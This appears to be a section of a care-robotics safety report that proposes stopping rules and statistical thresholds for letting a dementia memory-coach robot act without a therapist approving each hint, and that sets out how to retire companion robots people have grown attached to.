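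A detector can be a useful extra alarm, provided it can only alert an adult or pause the robot. The lack of an alarm is not evidence that someone is content, and the detector should not replace the observer, who can recognise a sign that nobody labelled in advance and can comfort the person.

### A sample stopping rule

Staff should agree on thresholds for stopping before the first session, because once sessions begin they may be tempted to finish one more exercise. Nobody seems to have published thresholds for a whole study of this kind, so these are proposals for the centre's ethics committee to challenge.

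Here, a serious event means an injury that needs treatment, or distress, disturbed sleep or loss of ability that lasts more than two days. The list of lasting signs is based partly on *Engagement Is Not Transfer* by Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), who asked guardians to watch for them after removing a robot from autistic children's homes.

| Applies to | Threshold | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
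| Session | A clear refusal, crying, shouting, hitting or any injury | End the session |
| Session | One possible sign, such as 30 seconds of unusual silence | Pause for up to two minutes; end the session if the sign persists or remains unclear |
| Session | A second pause | End the session |
| Person | Two sessions in a row end in distress, or distress lasts into the next day | Hold no more sessions until the therapist has reviewed them with the person and family |
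| Person | Either happens again | End the person's use of the robot; the therapist leads the exercises |
| Study | Three sessions in a block of 20 end in distress | Stop the learning and return to approving every hint |
| Study | One serious event, a broken fixed limit or a failed stop button | Stop all sessions until an independent reviewer allows them to resume |

The threshold of three in 20 is a compromise between unnecessary reviews and missed problems. If 5% of sessions would end in distress even with a good robot, a block has about a 7.5% chance of reaching the threshold by bad luck. If the true rate is 20%, the chance is about 79%. Twenty people with 20 sessions each would complete 20 blocks, so the centre should expect one or two unnecessary reviews even if the robot is working well, which is a small burden. If all three distressing sessions involve the same person, the robot may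 be a poor match for that person.

### How many sessions without a serious event are enough

Letting the coach act alone means the therapist no longer approves its hints. At first, she should still be in the room with the stop button.

The calculation used for the 37 autistic children also works for sessions, provided that they are independent and each has the same probability p of a serious event. The highest rate still compatible with n clean sessions, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5%:

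p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 sessions, p is about 11%. To show a rate below 1%, n must be greater than ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1, so the team needs 299 sessions.

| Sessions with no serious event | Highest compatible rate per session | One person's risk over 20 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 91% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 64% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% |

As the last column shows, 25 sessions without a serious event do not rule out the possibility that a robot would seriously harm nine in ten people over a ten-week course, though the true rate may be far lower. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 sessions if there are no serious events, and 473 if there is one.

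Repeated sessions with the same few people are weaker evidence than these figures suggest. If one person in 20 reacts very badly to the coach, a group of 15 has a 46% chance of including no such person, however many sessions the group completes. The team therefore needs to count people as well as sessions.

Sessions in which the therapist approved each hint do not count either, because she may have blocked a hint that would have caused harm. The team should start counting sessions once the robot chooses its own hints, and should record a serious event whenever she has to step in to prevent serious harm. If observers notice only half of the serious events, 25 sessions with none recorded are compatible with a true rate of about 23%.

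### When the policy keeps changing

The calculation assumes that p stays the same, but p may change each time the policy is updated after a session. Twenty-five sessions could then be single tests of 25 different policies. One clean session is compatible with a rate of up to 95%, so it provides almost no information about the latest policy.

When updates are small, yesterday's policy is some guide to today's. But a small change in the scores can make the robot switch from one hint to another, so a small update does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Kiwi's policy kept changing while it ran by itself in children's homes, so a calm first two weeks would have been limited evidence that the next two would be calm.

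| Remedy | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy | All later sessions test the same robot | The robot stops adapting as the person changes |
| Retest after each update | The evidence applies to the new policy | It takes too many sessions if updates are frequent |
| Return to supervision for each new person | Someone can catch an unexpected reaction | It takes staff time and can miss rare problems |

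Freezing the policy is the only one of these that makes the simple calculation valid for later sessions without more testing. But a frozen policy can become unsuitable as a person's dementia progresses, so the therapist should set a date to review it.

Full retesting is unrealistic for a small centre. With 20 people each attending two sessions a week, the centre would need seven and a half weeks to complete 299 sessions after each update. It could combine changes into one update between courses. Replaying old recordings through the new policy can reveal bad choices introduced by the update before anyone encounters them, but it can't show how a person would react.

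A new person brings new risks even if the robot's policy is frozen. Five supervised sessions would reveal most problems that occur in half of sessions, but a problem that occurs in one session in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

The memory coach should ideally adapt its hints to each person during supervised sessions, then have that person's policy frozen before the therapist stops approving each hint. Because each person has a separate policy, the centre can't simply pool all its sessions to prove that every policy is safe. Twenty sessions with one person without a problem are still consistent with a problem rate of up to 14%.

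The centre therefore cannot justify autonomy by the number of sessions alone. It must set fixed limits on the coach's movement, volume and topics that make serious harm unlikely whatever hint the coach chooses. The session count can then help check those limits, which stay the same for everyone. If a hint could cause serious harm without supervision, the therapist should still have to approve it. She should also resume approving every hint after a software change, a serious event or a marked change in the person's health.

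### Taking away a robot that someone has grown fond of

Losing a robot can cause distress. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the sudden shutdown of Moxie, a companion robot for children, when its maker closed the service. Parents received a letter to help them explain the shutdown, and videos showed children sobbing and pleading to save their robot friend. The company also offered a way to keep the robot running, but only at the last minute, and it required technical skill. Yang and colleagues showed some of the videos to 72 US adults, whose most common design suggestion was that basic functions should work offline. The researchers had selected videos of distressed children, so the study does not show how common such distress was.

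A planned removal can go much better. In the trial by Meng and colleagues, 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 either kept a talking desktop robot for eight weeks or had it put away. Guardians knew what reactions to expect and could pause the study if distress continued. They reported no sustained distress, and one child asked about the robot a few times before adapting after about a week. But all the children had owned the robot for three months or less, and a longer attachment may be harder to end. The study also excluded children with significant aggression or self-injury.

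Removing the robot may even have helped some children socially. Guardians' ratings of social motivation rose from 32.8 to 41.2 without the robot and fell from 35.1 to 30.2 with it. The children without it also improved on a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes. But anxiety fell only in the group that kept the robot. The guardians knew which group they were in, and 11 of the 18 who completed the study without the robot said they did more activities with their child. The extra attention may explain much of the improvement, which is a good reason to plan shared activities for the weeks after removing a robot.

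People with dementia also vary in how they react when a robot is taken away. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes care-home residents who used robots for video calls with relatives. After the robot left, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left." Another didn't mind, because he could still phone his family from his bed. Before removing a robot, staff should therefore find out what it does for each person and arrange another way to provide that.

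Sometimes the family can keep the robot. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) revisited 19 families four years after they had received a reading robot, and 18 still had it. Its basic functions worked without the company's servers. Children's attachment to the robot could still be painful. When the battery ran out, one nine-year-old cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" The one family that gave its robot away asked the child first, then passed it to a younger cousin. A family that keeps a learning robot should receive a version with learning switched off, along with charging instructions.

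In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), a father wanted to know how ending the relationship might affect a child before his family took a robot for a year. Families should have that conversation before the robot arrives. For the memory coach, the centre could then do the following:

- Put the last session on a calendar from the start, and mention it again each week, since some people will forget.
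- Have the therapist lead one of the two weekly sessions during the last three weeks.
- Hold a short goodbye, and offer a photograph to anyone who wants one.
- Give everyone the same truthful answer when they ask where the robot is.
- Check on each person after a week and again after a month.

Andriella and colleagues add that personalised behaviour should not persist by accident after a robot is retired. Before anyone else uses the coach, staff should check that it no longer mentions the last person's family or favourite songs.

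The stopping rule may also remove the coach overnight, with no time for a goodbye. If that happens, the therapist should lead the next session herself, at the usual time and with the same pictures.
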